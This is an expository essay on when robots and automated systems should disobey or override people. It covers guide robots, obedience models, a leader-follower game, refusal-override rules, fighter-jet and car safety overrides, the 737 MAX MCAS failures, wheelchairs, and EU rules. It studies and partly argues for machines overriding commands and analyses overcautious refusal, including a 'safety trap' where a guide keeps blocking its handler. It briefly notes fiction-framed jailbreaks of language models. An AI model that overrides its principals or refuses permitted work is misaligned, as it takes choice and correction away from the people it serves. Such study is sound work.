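Those tests judge one command at a time, but a guide has to consider a command's consequences. Trainers teach guide dogs to disobey a dangerous command, or even to insist on a different course. In *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge*, Mirsky and Stone (2021) propose building a robot that could do the same, and divide the skill into five steps. Suppose a blind woman at a crossing has a green light and tells her guide robot to go forward, but a driver is about to run the red.

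1. **Standing goals.** The robot has lasting aims, such as keeping its handler safe.
2. **Present instruction.** She wants it to go forward.
3. **Inferred plan.** From her usual route, the robot infers that she means to cross here and walk to the pharmacy.
4. **Consistency check.** It compares this plan with its aims and finds a conflict, because the plan would take her into the path of the car.
5. **Mediation.** It chooses a response. It might explain the problem, ask what she wants, suggest another crossing or, if necessary, override the command.

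A robot that infers a person's plan can object earlier and more mildly. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, gives the example of a handler who asks for a turn that is safe but leads towards a crossing she can't manage. If the robot suggests a different route at the turn, it won't have to refuse at the kerb. However, the plan is what the robot is most likely to get wrong, and its objection is a nuisance if she only wants to reach a bakery on the near side of the crossing.

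Mirsky also ranks disobedience by how much autonomy the machine normally has. At level 0 it has none and can only seem disobedient, for example when a motor fails. At level 1 it supports a person and may offer help that nobody asked for. A guide dog that refuses to cross is at level 2, and one that pulls its handler away from an obstacle is at level 3, because it briefly takes control. At level 4 a machine breaks a constraint on its work, for example when a warehouse robot leaves its fenced area to carry explosives away from a fire. At level 5 it rejects its whole mission.

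These levels don't measure how much choice the person keeps. One of Mirsky's examples for level 1 is a grammar checker that corrects a legal document after the user has dismissed the correction. The checker overrides an explicit refusal, yet it ranks a level below a dog that only stays where it is. Which of the five acts a machine performs is a better guide to how it affects people's choices.

### What an alarm at the kerb justifies

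The consistency check depends on the robot detecting the car, and its sensor will sometimes be wrong. Suppose that a car is coming in 2% of crossings. The sensor detects 95% of these cars, but also raises a false alarm at 5% of clear roads. In 1,000 crossings, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car coming | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Road clear | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

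Only 19 of the 68 alarms, or about 28%, sound when a car is coming. The sensor is right 95% of the time whether or not a car is coming, but the road is clear so often that most of the alarms are false.

The robot should still stop. If a short wait counts as a loss of 1, walking on after an alarm makes sense only if stepping in front of a car counts as a loss of less than about 3.6 (1 ÷ 0.28), and stepping in front of a car is far worse than that. Over 1,000 crossings, stopping at every alarm makes the handler wait needlessly 49 times and keeps her from stepping in front of a car 19 times.

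The same alarm doesn't justify pulling her somewhere else. Once the robot has stopped, she is standing on the kerb, so pulling her would prevent hardly any more collisions. But it could make her fall. If one pull in 50 did, 68 alarms would lead to about 1.4 falls, one of them on a road with no car. A pull can also leave a blind person unsure which way she is facing.

If she is already halfway across, the answer may change, because standing still could leave her in the car's path. Suppose a car would hit her half the time if she stopped and a tenth of the time if the robot pulled her clear. With a 28% chance of a car, pulling her clear lowers the risk of a collision by 0.28 × (0.5 − 0.1), or about 11 percentage points, which is worth a 2% risk of a fall.

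Stopping also gives the sensor time for another reading. If the errors in the two readings are independent, a second alarm raises the chance of a car to 88%, and a clear reading brings it back down to 2%. In practice, a reflection in a shop window that caused one false alarm will probably cause another a second later.

A robot could avoid almost all harm by refusing nearly everything, so a fair test must also count needless refusals. *When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) does this in simulation. A simulated person gives safe and risky commands, and the robot can comply, refuse in several styles, ask for clarification or suggest something safer. A robot that always complied caused harm on 70% of the risky commands. One trained by trial and reward caused harm on 1.7% and refused about 14 times per run.

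Kuzmenko and Shvai also tested the trained robot with unfamiliar simulated people and noisier estimates of risk. The share of risky commands that led to harm rose to 9.9%, even though the robot refused nearly twice as often. Some of these tests also made commands more dangerous, which probably explains part of the rise. In familiar conditions, a robot trained without the options to ask for clarification or suggest alternatives caused harm on 5% of risky commands, about three times the rate of the robot that had both options. Robots seem to be safer when they can do something other than obey or refuse.

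How the robot refuses may matter too, as Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) argue. Kuzmenko and Shvai asked 54 people, mostly young and living in Ukraine, to rate robots that received dangerous requests, such as lifting a crate above their rated capacity. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust averaged 2.8 for robots that complied, 6.1 for those that refused and expressed concern, and 6.2 for those that refused and offered an alternative. But all ten requests were clearly dangerous, so every refusal was correct. The ratings don't show how people would feel about a guide when 49 of its 68 alarms make it stop for no reason.

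### When departing from orders helps

A robot can also be wrong about what a person wants. Suppose the owner likes her wine glasses on the top shelf. She asks for this four times out of five, but when she is tired she says the bottom shelf by mistake. An obedient robot puts the glasses in the right place 80% of the time. A robot that follows the majority of her last five orders gets it right 94% of the time, as long as her slips are random and her preference stays the same. This robot disobeys about 19 orders in 100, wrongly in about two of them.

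*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyses in general terms when a robot should disobey a person. The robot describes each possible action by a set of features, such as how fragile the glass is and how high the shelf is. It estimates how much the person cares about each feature from her orders, then takes the action that scores best by that estimate. Its "autonomy advantage" is the average value of what it does minus the average value of what she ordered. A robot that follows every order has an advantage of zero, so a robot can improve on her orders only by sometimes disobeying them.

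Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that makes the best possible use of a person's orders never does worse on average than an obedient one. The two do equally well only if the person never makes a mistake. People who make more mistakes gain more from such a robot in the end, but the robot takes longer to learn from them because their orders are less reliable evidence.

The proof assumes that the robot's model of the person is right. Suppose the model covers how fragile the glasses are and how high each shelf is, but not who is coming to dinner. The owner's aunt, who uses a wheelchair, is coming tonight, so the owner asks the robot to put the glasses on the bottom shelf. The robot can't represent the owner's reason, so it treats the order as another slip and puts the glasses out of the aunt's reach.

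In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots that were missing features obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than if they had followed orders. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to but eventually gained the full advantage. This makes sense because the fewer of a person's reasons a robot can represent, the more sensible orders it will mistake for errors. A developer who isn't sure what people care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

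A robot can sometimes detect that its model is missing features. For example, it can obey the first ten orders and check whether it would have chosen each ordered action if that order were its only evidence. With the right model, the robot's choice should nearly always match the order, because almost any sensible order is the best action for someone with suitable preferences. If the two often differ, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this check improved the results when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't.

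The simulated people in these experiments make random mistakes, whereas real people tend to repeat theirs. If an owner always forgets how hot the oven gets, the robot would learn to ignore the heat too. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but err on the side of obedience until their models are better. The language models of 2026 can represent far more human reasons than these robots could, but they still can't take the aunt into account unless someone mentions her.

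### A game between handler and guide

The guide robot has reason to disobey when it sees a car that its handler can't, even if it doesn't know her wishes better than she does. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models this as a game between a leader and a follower. The leader, who represents the handler, proposes an action, and the follower carries it out or blocks it. After a block, both stay where they are and the leader proposes another action.

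Some actions reach the goal, some harm the leader and the rest do neither. The leader can recognise the ones that reach the goal, but can't tell the harmful ones from the rest. The follower can tell all of them apart. The game ends when the leader reaches the goal and gets +1, or comes to harm and gets −1. The follower has its own payoffs, shown here in the version that Hornig and Mirsky propose for training robots.

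| | Follower obeys | Follower blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful proposal | −1 | +1 |
| Harmless proposal | 0 | −1 |

The follower does best by blocking harmful proposals and obeying all others. If there is a safe route to the goal and both sides play as well as they can, they reach it in a finite number of steps, even though the follower gets no reward for reaching it. This could make the robot simpler to build, since its safety software could work without information about the handler's destination.

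If there is no safe way to the goal, the handler and guide can end up in what Hornig and Mirsky call a safety trap. For example, they might be on a traffic island with constant traffic on both sides. The handler keeps asking to cross and the guide keeps blocking her, so she is safe but can't get anywhere. The guide earns a point for each of these blocks, so it scores higher in the trap than by reaching the goal. The handler can counter this by insisting on actions that reach the goal while they are still available, because the guide loses a point each time it blocks one.

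A developer could remove the follower's incentive to find more harmful proposals to block by giving it no reward for blocking them and keeping the penalty for harm. The follower would still block harmful proposals to avoid the penalty.

Hornig and Mirsky assume that the follower always knows which actions are harmful, though they accept that real systems make mistakes. With the sensor from the crossing, these payoffs give the wrong answer. After an alarm, the follower's average payoff is 0.28 − 0.72 = −0.44 if it blocks and −0.28 if it obeys, so under these payoffs it should lead her into the road. The payoffs treat a needless wait as just as bad as a collision, and the follower would block only if the chance of a car were above one in three. If leading her into a car counted as −100, the follower would block after every alarm. The game can be used to work out how each side should act on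 what it knows, but someone must first decide how much worse a collision is than a wait.

### Preventing hidden harm and respecting a person's choice

The case for letting a robot override a person is strongest when the person can't see the danger and would act differently if they could. A blind handler who tells her guide to go forward doesn't want to walk in front of a car, and she chose a guide that would stop her. When it stops, it disobeys her command but does what she got it for. The robot may also have no time to explain the danger first. It would be very hard to defend a kitchen robot that detected a gas leak but still lit the hob because its owner had asked it to.

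John Stuart Mill allowed for such cases in *On Liberty* (1859), although he generally opposed interfering with people for their own good. If someone is about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may hold him back, because the person crossing doesn't want to fall into the river. But Mill thought that if the danger isn't certain, an adult of sound mind should only be warned, since only he can judge whether the risk is worth it. An alarm that is right 28% of the time leaves the danger far from certain. It justifies a pause long enough to tell the handler what the sensor has detected, but on Mill's view she should then decide what to do.

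The main objection to overriding a person's decision is that information about a danger doesn't show what matters to her. She may have noticed the risk and accepted it. A robot that keeps her from every ladder and sharp knife might lengthen her life, but she would no longer be living quite as she chose.

Mirsky acknowledges that responsibility also becomes harder to assign as machines get more discretion to override people. If the owner switches on the hob and starts a fire, it is fairly clear who did it. But if the robot cuts the power and her dinner guests get undercooked chicken, the blame might fall on her, the manufacturer or whoever trained the policy.

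The robot's errors also repeat more widely than a human guide's, because a manufacturer's software runs in every robot it sells. If 10,000 handlers each cross four roads a day, and their robots pull them aside at every alarm, the earlier figures imply about 54 falls a day (40,000 × 0.068 × 0.02). Another risk, Mirsky points out, is that someone could exploit a robot's ability to disobey its owner, just as users already get language models to drop their safety rules by presenting a harmful request as fiction. A burglar might persuade the robot that its owner is in danger and that it must unlock the door.

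Mirsky recommends starting with settings where the robot's goals match the person's, clearly defining what the robot may do alone, and leaving ultimate control with its human designers. This protects people from a robot that sets its own rules, but it doesn't by itself give the handler any control, because the designers may prefer a robot that never lets her take a risk.

Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues (2023), in *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, ran four experiments with 2,150 people in total, using stories in which a doctor orders a nurse to medicate an unwilling patient by force. People accepted forced medication less from a robot nurse than from a human one. They also preferred nurses of either kind who respected the patient's refusal to those who followed the order, whether or not the patient survived.

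In this story, the robot has to disobey the doctor to respect the patient's explicit refusal. Whether robots should be obedient therefore depends partly on whose decision they are obeying. The experiments are a limited guide to policy because they measure what people approve of in a story. The medicine in the story also wasn't indispensable, according to the Psychology of Technology Institute's *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines*. People might judge differently if the patient would certainly die without it.

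How a home robot responds to a refusal should depend largely on the person's reason. Suppose an 80-year-old woman refuses her blood pressure tablet because it makes her dizzy. The robot can record the missed dose, but it can't feel her dizziness. It should tell her the risk of skipping the tablet, offer to call her pharmacist and put the tablet away. If it hid the tablet in her soup, it would override her refusal without giving her a chance to object.

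If she asks for another tablet because she has forgotten taking one an hour ago, the robot has better grounds to refuse. It has logged that tablet, and too high a dose could make her faint. But the log may be wrong, perhaps because the earlier tablet rolled under the sofa. She or the pharmacist should be able to correct the log, which would be difficult if the robot simply locked the cupboard.

If she no longer understands what the tablet is for, her refusal carries less weight, but the decision passes to whoever has legal authority to act for her, not to the robot. Her refusal may also be right for a reason nobody has thought of. She might refuse because the tablet is the wrong colour, and the robot might have opened the lodger's box by mistake. As in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' Off-Switch Game, her refusal may give the robot information it lacks.

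### Which refusals people should be able to override

Robots that are allowed to refuse instructions may refuse wrongly, so people need a way to overrule them. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026), Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues argue that users should be able to overrule some refusals but not all. The table gives their position on each reason a robot might have for refusing.

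| Reason for refusing | Can the user override it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No | Making a sandwich in a house with no food |
| It would endanger the user | Yes | Lifting her over an icy step |
| It would endanger others | No | Running a machine with workers in the way |
| It would damage the robot | In an emergency | Driving a robot taxi off-road |
| It is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes | An illegal U-turn in an empty street |
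| It is inefficient | In an emergency | Mopping a floor that another robot will clean later |

The robot has to give reasons for refusing. To overrule it, the user has to show that she has the authority to do so and accept liability for the result. If the objection is legal or ethical, she and the robot also have to discuss it, and she must understand which norm she is breaking. Endangering the user is different from endangering others because an operator can consent to a risk to himself, but the workers near his machine haven't consented to the risk to them.

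That reasoning should also limit some of the overrides that Slavkovik and colleagues allow. In one of their examples, an assistant refuses to send phishing emails because it would be wrong. Users can override refusals of unethical tasks, so a user who accepted liability could apparently make the assistant send the emails, although the recipients have consented no more than the workers have. It would be more consistent to disallow the override whenever the act would seriously harm someone else, physically or financially.

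Their treatment of the crossing is inconsistent too. In their discussion, they write that the user should have no power to order the robot forward, because obeying would lead directly to serious harm. Yet in their summary, they allow the user to override the robot when only the user is in danger. The example may be harder to classify than either rule suggests, since a driver who swerves to avoid the user could hit someone else.

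In practice, a short delay could resolve most of these conflicts. The user can't listen to a justification, prove her authority and accept liability in the two seconds before a car arrives. The robot could refuse to move for ten seconds after an alarm, then let her insist. By then a real car would normally have passed, and a false alarm would have delayed her by only ten seconds. She could also let go of the handle and walk, so even a refusal she couldn't override would restrict her less than a locked door.

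Slavkovik and colleagues also consider a robot that refuses to bring a beer to an alcoholic. Under their rules he can overrule it, because the main danger is to himself. But suppose he told the robot last week, when he was sober, to refuse him. Bringing the beer would then respect what he wants now but go against what he decided earlier, and the rules don't specify which takes priority. He could settle this in advance by choosing how long the robot should wait before acting on a change of mind, for example until the next morning.

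Requiring the user to accept liability is less convincing. She may not be able to sign away the claims of a neighbour whose house burns down, and a court might still hold the manufacturer liable even if she told the robot she accepted responsibility. The requirement could also give manufacturers a reason to design robots that refuse too often, since each overruled refusal would shift some of the blame to the user.

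A robot's refusal also has to be more accurate when nobody can overrule it. A fire could hurt the lodger upstairs, so by these rules the owner can't make the robot restore power to a hob with a towel on it. That is reasonable if there really is a towel, because she can get the power back by moving it. But if the camera has mistaken the pattern on the hob for a towel, she has nothing to move and can't cook unless the hob also has a switch the robot doesn't control.

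## What happens when machines override people in practice

Fighter jets, cars, airliners and powered wheelchairs already carry software that overrides the person at the controls or cancels part of a command. Most of this software doesn't learn in use; engineers write or train it, test it, and don't change it until the next release. Clinical robots are similar. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* reports that most of them still work in narrow settings, follow fixed behaviours or need close control by a clinician.

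These machines therefore provide evidence of how well a fixed trigger works, but not of what happens when the trigger changes with practice, as the kitchen robot's might after a month of looking at tea towels. They also rarely have to infer what a person prefers, because they mostly prevent collisions and hardly anyone wants a collision.

### A fighter jet that waits until the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes over a jet that is about to hit the ground. Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they faint in a hard turn or lose track of which way is up. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

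The system takes the jet's position, speed and attitude from the navigation equipment and combines them with a stored map of the terrain. It keeps predicting the path the jet would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at five times the force of gravity. When that path would only just clear the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre. It returns control to the pilot a few seconds later, once the jet is climbing.

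Waiting this long keeps the system from interfering with pilots who fly low on purpose. Suppose a jet is diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres a second, so it loses 125 metres of height each second. If it takes a second to roll upright and loses roughly another 215 metres pulling up, the system can wait until the jet is about 340 metres up, plus a safety margin. A pilot who plans to pull up at 500 metres will do so about a second before the system would act. If the system took over at 1,000 metres, it would interrupt every such dive. The US Air Force's Air Combat Command has a design rule that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground.

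The pilot can override Auto GCAS, as Defence Blog notes, but doesn't have to do anything for it to work. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes a video of the system's fourth confirmed save. Auto GCAS treats the pilot's silence as permission, which makes sense when failing to intervene would almost certainly be fatal.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, perhaps because it is more recent. Both organisations helped develop the system, but when a jet pulls out of a dive while its pilot is unconscious, it is hard to credit anything else. The laboratory also claims that the system could prevent an estimated 98% of F-16 pilot deaths from ground collisions, or about 74% of all F-16 pilot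 deaths (0.98 × 0.75). The counts of saves don't show how often the system took over needlessly.

### Cars that brake for the driver

Automatic emergency braking uses sensors such as cameras and radar to detect an imminent collision and brakes if the driver hasn't. The best evidence that it works comes from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) links equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states.

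The analysis takes the ratio of crashes a system should prevent to crashes it shouldn't affect, and compares that ratio between cars with and without the system. If cars without the system ran into the vehicle ahead 100 times for every 100 unrelated crashes, and cars with it did so 51 times, the reduction would be 49%.

| System | Crashes it should prevent | Reduction, all crashes | Reduction, moderate or worse injury |
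|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Hitting the vehicle ahead | 49.1% | 55.3% |
| Pedestrian emergency braking | Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar | 8.5% (injury crashes only) | 7.9% |
| Lane departure warning alone | Leaving the road | Not significant | Not significant |
| Warning plus steering correction | Leaving the road | 5.3% | 9.2% |

The last two rows are relevant to how much choice a machine should leave people. A warning leaves the driver entirely free, but it had a measurable effect only when combined with software that steers. The effects are small, and drivers may have switched the warnings off. PARTS has data on which systems each car was built with, but not on whether they were on at the time of the crash.

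Emergency braking has also improved. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), an earlier report on the same vehicles, found that emergency braking prevented 46% of front-to-rear crashes in models from 2015 to 2017 and 52% in models from 2021 to 2023. The gain came from new generations of equipment, which engineers could test before release, rather than from cars learning from their owners.

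The main drawback of automatic braking is that it sometimes activates when nothing is in the way. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports that the agency has been investigating certain Freightliner trucks since May 2023, after 18 complaints that they braked with no obstacle in the road. Some trucks came to a complete stop in their lane. Truck drivers have blamed false activations on shadows from overpasses and on guardrails along bends.

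A car can't always wait as long as a fighter jet does. A car travelling at speed *v* and slowing at rate *a* must start braking at least *v*/2*a* seconds before it would hit a stationary obstacle. At 0.9 g, which is hard braking on a dry road, that is 0.8 seconds at 50 km/h and 1.6 seconds at 100 km/h. A driver who means to change lanes might still be heading for the obstacle 1.6 seconds before impact, so a system that must avoid every collision at high speed will sometimes brake when the driver was about to steer around the obstacle.

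Carmakers raised this problem when they objected to a US safety standard for new cars. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) explains the standard and answers the objections. The standard requires cars to avoid touching the vehicle ahead in tests at up to 100 km/h and to brake for pedestrians. Toyota argued that systems would have to brake earlier at high speeds, and that no design can predict what the driver in front intends. Toyota and Volkswagen asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h.

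NHTSA refused, estimating that allowing such contact with pedestrians would lead to 2,192 more minor injuries, 31 moderate ones, three serious ones and one death a year. It had no comparable estimate for needless braking, so it assumed that the rate would stay the same as in current cars, and noted that the expected benefits were 17 to 21 times the costs. It also included two tests for false activation and relies on recalls for the rest. The carmakers had no data on needless braking either. But the braking arithmetic suggests it will become more common at high speeds unless the sensors improve, so NHTSA's assumption seems optimistic.

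The standard also bans a switch whose only purpose is to turn emergency braking off, with an exception for law enforcement. It allows the system to switch off as a side effect of another function, such as a towing mode. Volkswagen submitted data on more than 30,000 cars in Europe, where drivers do have an off switch. Over 12 million trips, only 0.2% of the cars, or about 60, had emergency braking switched off more than ten times. NHTSA replied that American roads and driving habits differ. The data suggest that few drivers find the system annoying enough to keep disabling it, but they don't prove that Americans would leave such a switch alone.

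The United Nations regulation that European cars follow requires a way to cancel automatic braking that has already begun, for instance by pressing the accelerator hard. A driver who knows that the obstacle is a shadow can then carry on without turning the system off and losing its protection for the rest of the trip.

The US braking standard may take effect later than planned. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, dated 24 November 2026, proposes moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. Despite the title, the change isn't final, and the public has 60 days to comment. NHTSA says the technology has progressed less than expected, because 2025 models still struggle to avoid contact at high speed and in poor light. It now also wants data on needless braking. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*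 reports that a carmakers' lawsuit against the standard has been on hold since February 2025.

The industry group behind the lawsuit says the automatic emergency braking standard would make cars brake erratically unless it is substantially changed. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calls the proposed delay unnecessary and dangerous, according to Perez (2026) in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*. Most new cars already have emergency braking, so the dispute is about how well it must work. By the end of 2023, 20 carmakers had fitted it to at least 95% of their vehicles, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*.

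### An airliner that kept pushing its nose down

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how badly an override can go wrong. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was designed to push the nose down only when the wing met the oncoming air at an angle steep enough to risk a stall, and only while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. But MCAS used just one of the aircraft's two sensors for this angle at a time, so a single faulty sensor could set it off in normal flight.

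Each time MCAS activated, it could tilt the horizontal part of the tail by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds. The pilots could interrupt this with switches on the control column, but if the sensor reading was still high, MCAS started again five seconds after they released them. Pulling the column back, which stopped other unwanted movements of the tail on a 737, had no effect on MCAS. To end it, the pilots had to flip a pair of cutout switches, which disconnected the motor that moved the tail.

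According to the US House transportation committee's 2020 report on the aircraft, Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual with the regulator's agreement. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, who countered it less strongly. The aircraft crashed into the sea with 189 people on board.

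The same aircraft had flown with the same fault the day before. The crew on that flight hadn't heard of MCAS either, but a third pilot in the cockpit helped them work out what to do. They used the cutout switches and landed safely.

By the following March, Boeing had told airlines about MCAS and the switches. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 used the switches to disconnect the motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the hand wheel that moves the tail without it. They appear to have reconnected the motor. MCAS then acted again, and all 157 people on board died. American and French investigators thought the Ethiopian accident report gave too little weight to the crew's performance. Even so, a way to cancel the machine's action is a weak safeguard if it works only when tired or frightened people use it within seconds.

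The US aviation regulator allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS. The system now compares the readings from both sensors and switches off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column. They also train for such failures in a simulator.

### Wheelchairs that refuse part of a command

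An anti-collision wheelchair uses sensors to measure the distance to the nearest obstacle, and its software reduces the speed the user sets with the joystick. A simple rule caps the speed at √(2*ad*), the fastest speed from which the chair can stop within distance *d* if it slows at rate *a*. With *a* at 1 metre per second squared, the user can travel at up to 1 metre per second when the obstacle is half a metre away, and at up to 0.45 metres per second when it is 10 centimetres away. At the obstacle, the cap is zero, so pushing the joystick forward does nothing.

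In the *SWADAPT1* trial (2021), Leblong, Fraudet and colleagues tested an add-on with infrared sensors on 23 powered wheelchair users with neurological conditions. On the hardest of three courses, 14 of them (61%) collided with something when driving without the add-on, compared with nine (39%) when driving with it. This result is encouraging but imprecise, because it rests on a difference of five people. The add-on didn't slow them down. The people with most to gain may be those whom clinicians consider unsafe to drive at all, but the participants were all regular drivers.

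In 2013, How, Wang and Mihailidis tried a camera-based wheelchair system with older adults who had cognitive impairments. The system stopped the wheelchair in front of obstacles and gave spoken directions around them. Only two participants completed the trial. They had fewer collisions and found driving less demanding, but they didn't finish the course any faster.

Users' views seem to depend on what they expect to lose. Kairy, Rushton and colleagues (2014) showed 12 wheelchair users and four caregivers a video about intelligent wheelchairs, then interviewed them. The participants were cautiously optimistic and thought obstacle avoidance would help in some situations they found difficult, but also had concerns about using such a chair. The interviews don't show how people feel after a month in a chair that repeatedly blocks their commands.

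Unlike a driver, a wheelchair user often wants to get very close to an obstacle. She has to put her knees under a table to eat at it, and she has to push some doors with her footrest to get through them. A chair that follows the rule above would stop before it reached the table or the door. She needs a way to tell the chair that the contact is deliberate, even if the joystick is the only control she can reach.

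### Five conditions, tested against the cases

An override seems more likely to help if it has a narrow trigger, uses independent sensors, is brief, shows why it happened and has a cancel control that works. The table compares the four machines on these conditions.

| Condition | Auto GCAS | Emergency braking | Original MCAS | Anti-collision wheelchair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow trigger | Yes | Mostly | Only if the sensor worked | No, any nearby obstacle |
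| Independent sensing | Partly, from navigation data and a map | Often, from a camera and radar | No | Depends on the model |
| Short action | A few seconds | Usually, but some trucks stopped in their lane | No, it repeated | No, it lasts until the obstacle is gone |
| Visible reason | Marks on the pilot's display | A sound and a light | None | Depends on the model |
| A cancel that works | Yes | Often | Only the cutout switches, if used early | Depends on the model |

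Four machines are too few to establish how much each condition matters, especially since MCAS failed almost every condition. The two Lion Air flights are a more useful comparison because the aircraft and the fault were the same. On the first flight, switches that cancelled the movement were enough to save everyone, even though the sensor was wrong and nobody knew why the movement was happening. Knowing why might have helped the second crew find the same switches.

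A narrow trigger doesn't help if the sensor behind it is wrong. Comparing two sensors reduces that risk. If each gives a false reading on one flight in 1,000 and their faults are unrelated, both will be wrong on the same flight about once in a million flights. But the system has to stop protecting people when the sensors disagree, because it can't determine which one is right. The redesigned MCAS stays off in that case. Similarly, NHTSA's standard requires a car to warn its driver when it detects that a fault or a blocked sensor has weakened its emergency braking, and allows it to then reduce what the system does.

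Keeping an override short limits the harm when everything else has failed. A jet that pulls up by mistake gives its pilot a few unpleasant seconds, but a truck that stops by mistake is left standing in traffic as an obstacle. The wheelchair's override can last too long even when its sensor correctly detects a table, because the table stays where it is.

Showing the reason for an override and offering a way to cancel it help only people who can use them. An unconscious pilot, who gains the most from Auto GCAS, can't see the reason or cancel. Both features are there for a pilot who is awake and has information the system lacks.

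A kitchen robot that cuts the power to a hob because its camera detects a tea towel would do badly on this test. It has one kind of sensor, and its action lasts until somebody reverses it, which its owner may not be able to do. It would do better if a heat sensor had to confirm the danger, if the robot told its owner what it had detected, and if a button on the hob restored the power. Unlike the jet and the car, it would still lack a trigger that engineers had tested in its present form, because retraining changes the towel detector after it has been tested.

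### The human's last word in EU law

The US braking standard requires machines to override people and limits how far people can prevent it. By contrast, Article 14 of the EU AI Act (2024) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's decisions, and to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

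Article 14 doesn't forbid a protective override. A robot could cut the power to the hob, as long as the person who oversees it could normally reverse the decision. Under the words "appropriate and proportionate", the robot might be allowed to make her wait ten seconds, or to refuse her altogether while someone else is in danger, as Slavkovik and colleagues would prefer. Courts haven't ruled on this because the duty doesn't apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

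Under Article 14, the person who can overrule a machine doesn't have to be the person it overrides. In a care home, for example, a nurse may oversee a robot that blocks a resident's commands. The design could satisfy Article 14 even if only the nurse, and not the resident, can reverse the robot's decision.

The article would also apply to few of the machines described above. The AI Act excludes military systems and leaves cars and civil aircraft largely to their own safety laws. In other machines, AI generally counts as high-risk if it performs a safety function and an outside body must assess the product. The detector that cuts the power to the hob might qualify, but the policy that loads plates probably wouldn't. Legislators negotiating the Omnibus also discussed leaving AI in machinery to machinery law, so a manufacturer has to check the amended text to find out which rules apply to its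 robot.

The EU Machinery Regulation (2023), which applies from 20 January 2027, covers "self-evolving behaviour", meaning behaviour that changes after the machine leaves the factory. Manufacturers must assess the hazards that could arise as the machine develops in the way they intended. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. Neither the machine nor its operator may change safety settings in ways that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. It must also be possible to correct the machine at all times.

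Under these rules, a robot may learn to hold a glass better but not to ignore its own force limit. If machine learning performs the safety function, as in a towel detector that determines when to cut the power, an outside body has to assess the machine before the manufacturer can sell it. The control system also has to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer has to be able to keep those data for a year. After a false shutdown, the data could show what the camera detected, although recordings of people would also fall under data-protection law.

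Autonomous mobile machines must have a supervisory function that lets a remote supervisor see what the machine is doing and when it needs help, and stop it, restart it or move it to a safe position. The machine must not operate while this function is inactive. A robot that practises while everyone sleeps would have trouble meeting this rule unless the manufacturer provides a supervisor.

The EU's Machinery Regulation also generally requires machines to have an emergency stop that works in every mode and stops the danger quickly without creating new risks. It allows exceptions where such a stop wouldn't reduce the risk. The stop may also trigger a protective movement if needed, for example to release a trapped hand. The regulation excludes many domestic electrical appliances that other EU laws cover, so it may apply to a hospital robot but not to a similar one in a home.

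### Stops in the robot safety standards

International standards contain the engineering detail. They are voluntary, but manufacturers usually show that a product meets EU rules by following the standards the EU has formally recognised.

| Standard | Edition | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2 | 2025 | Industrial robots and their installation, including work alongside people |
| ISO 13482 | 2014, with a revision under way | Personal care robots |
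| ISO 13849-1 | 2023 | How reliable safety-related controls must be |
| ISO 13850 | 2015 | Emergency stops |

ISO 13482 is the closest match for a household robot. Its revision will cover service robots more broadly, so a manufacturer should check which edition is in force.

The standards distinguish an emergency stop, which a person triggers, from a protective stop, which the robot's safety system triggers by itself. If someone walks too close to an industrial robot, a protective stop can halt the arm even though the operator wants it to continue. In this sense, the standards call for a robot override. This kind of override suits machines that are safe once they stop moving, because a false alarm then does little more than waste time.

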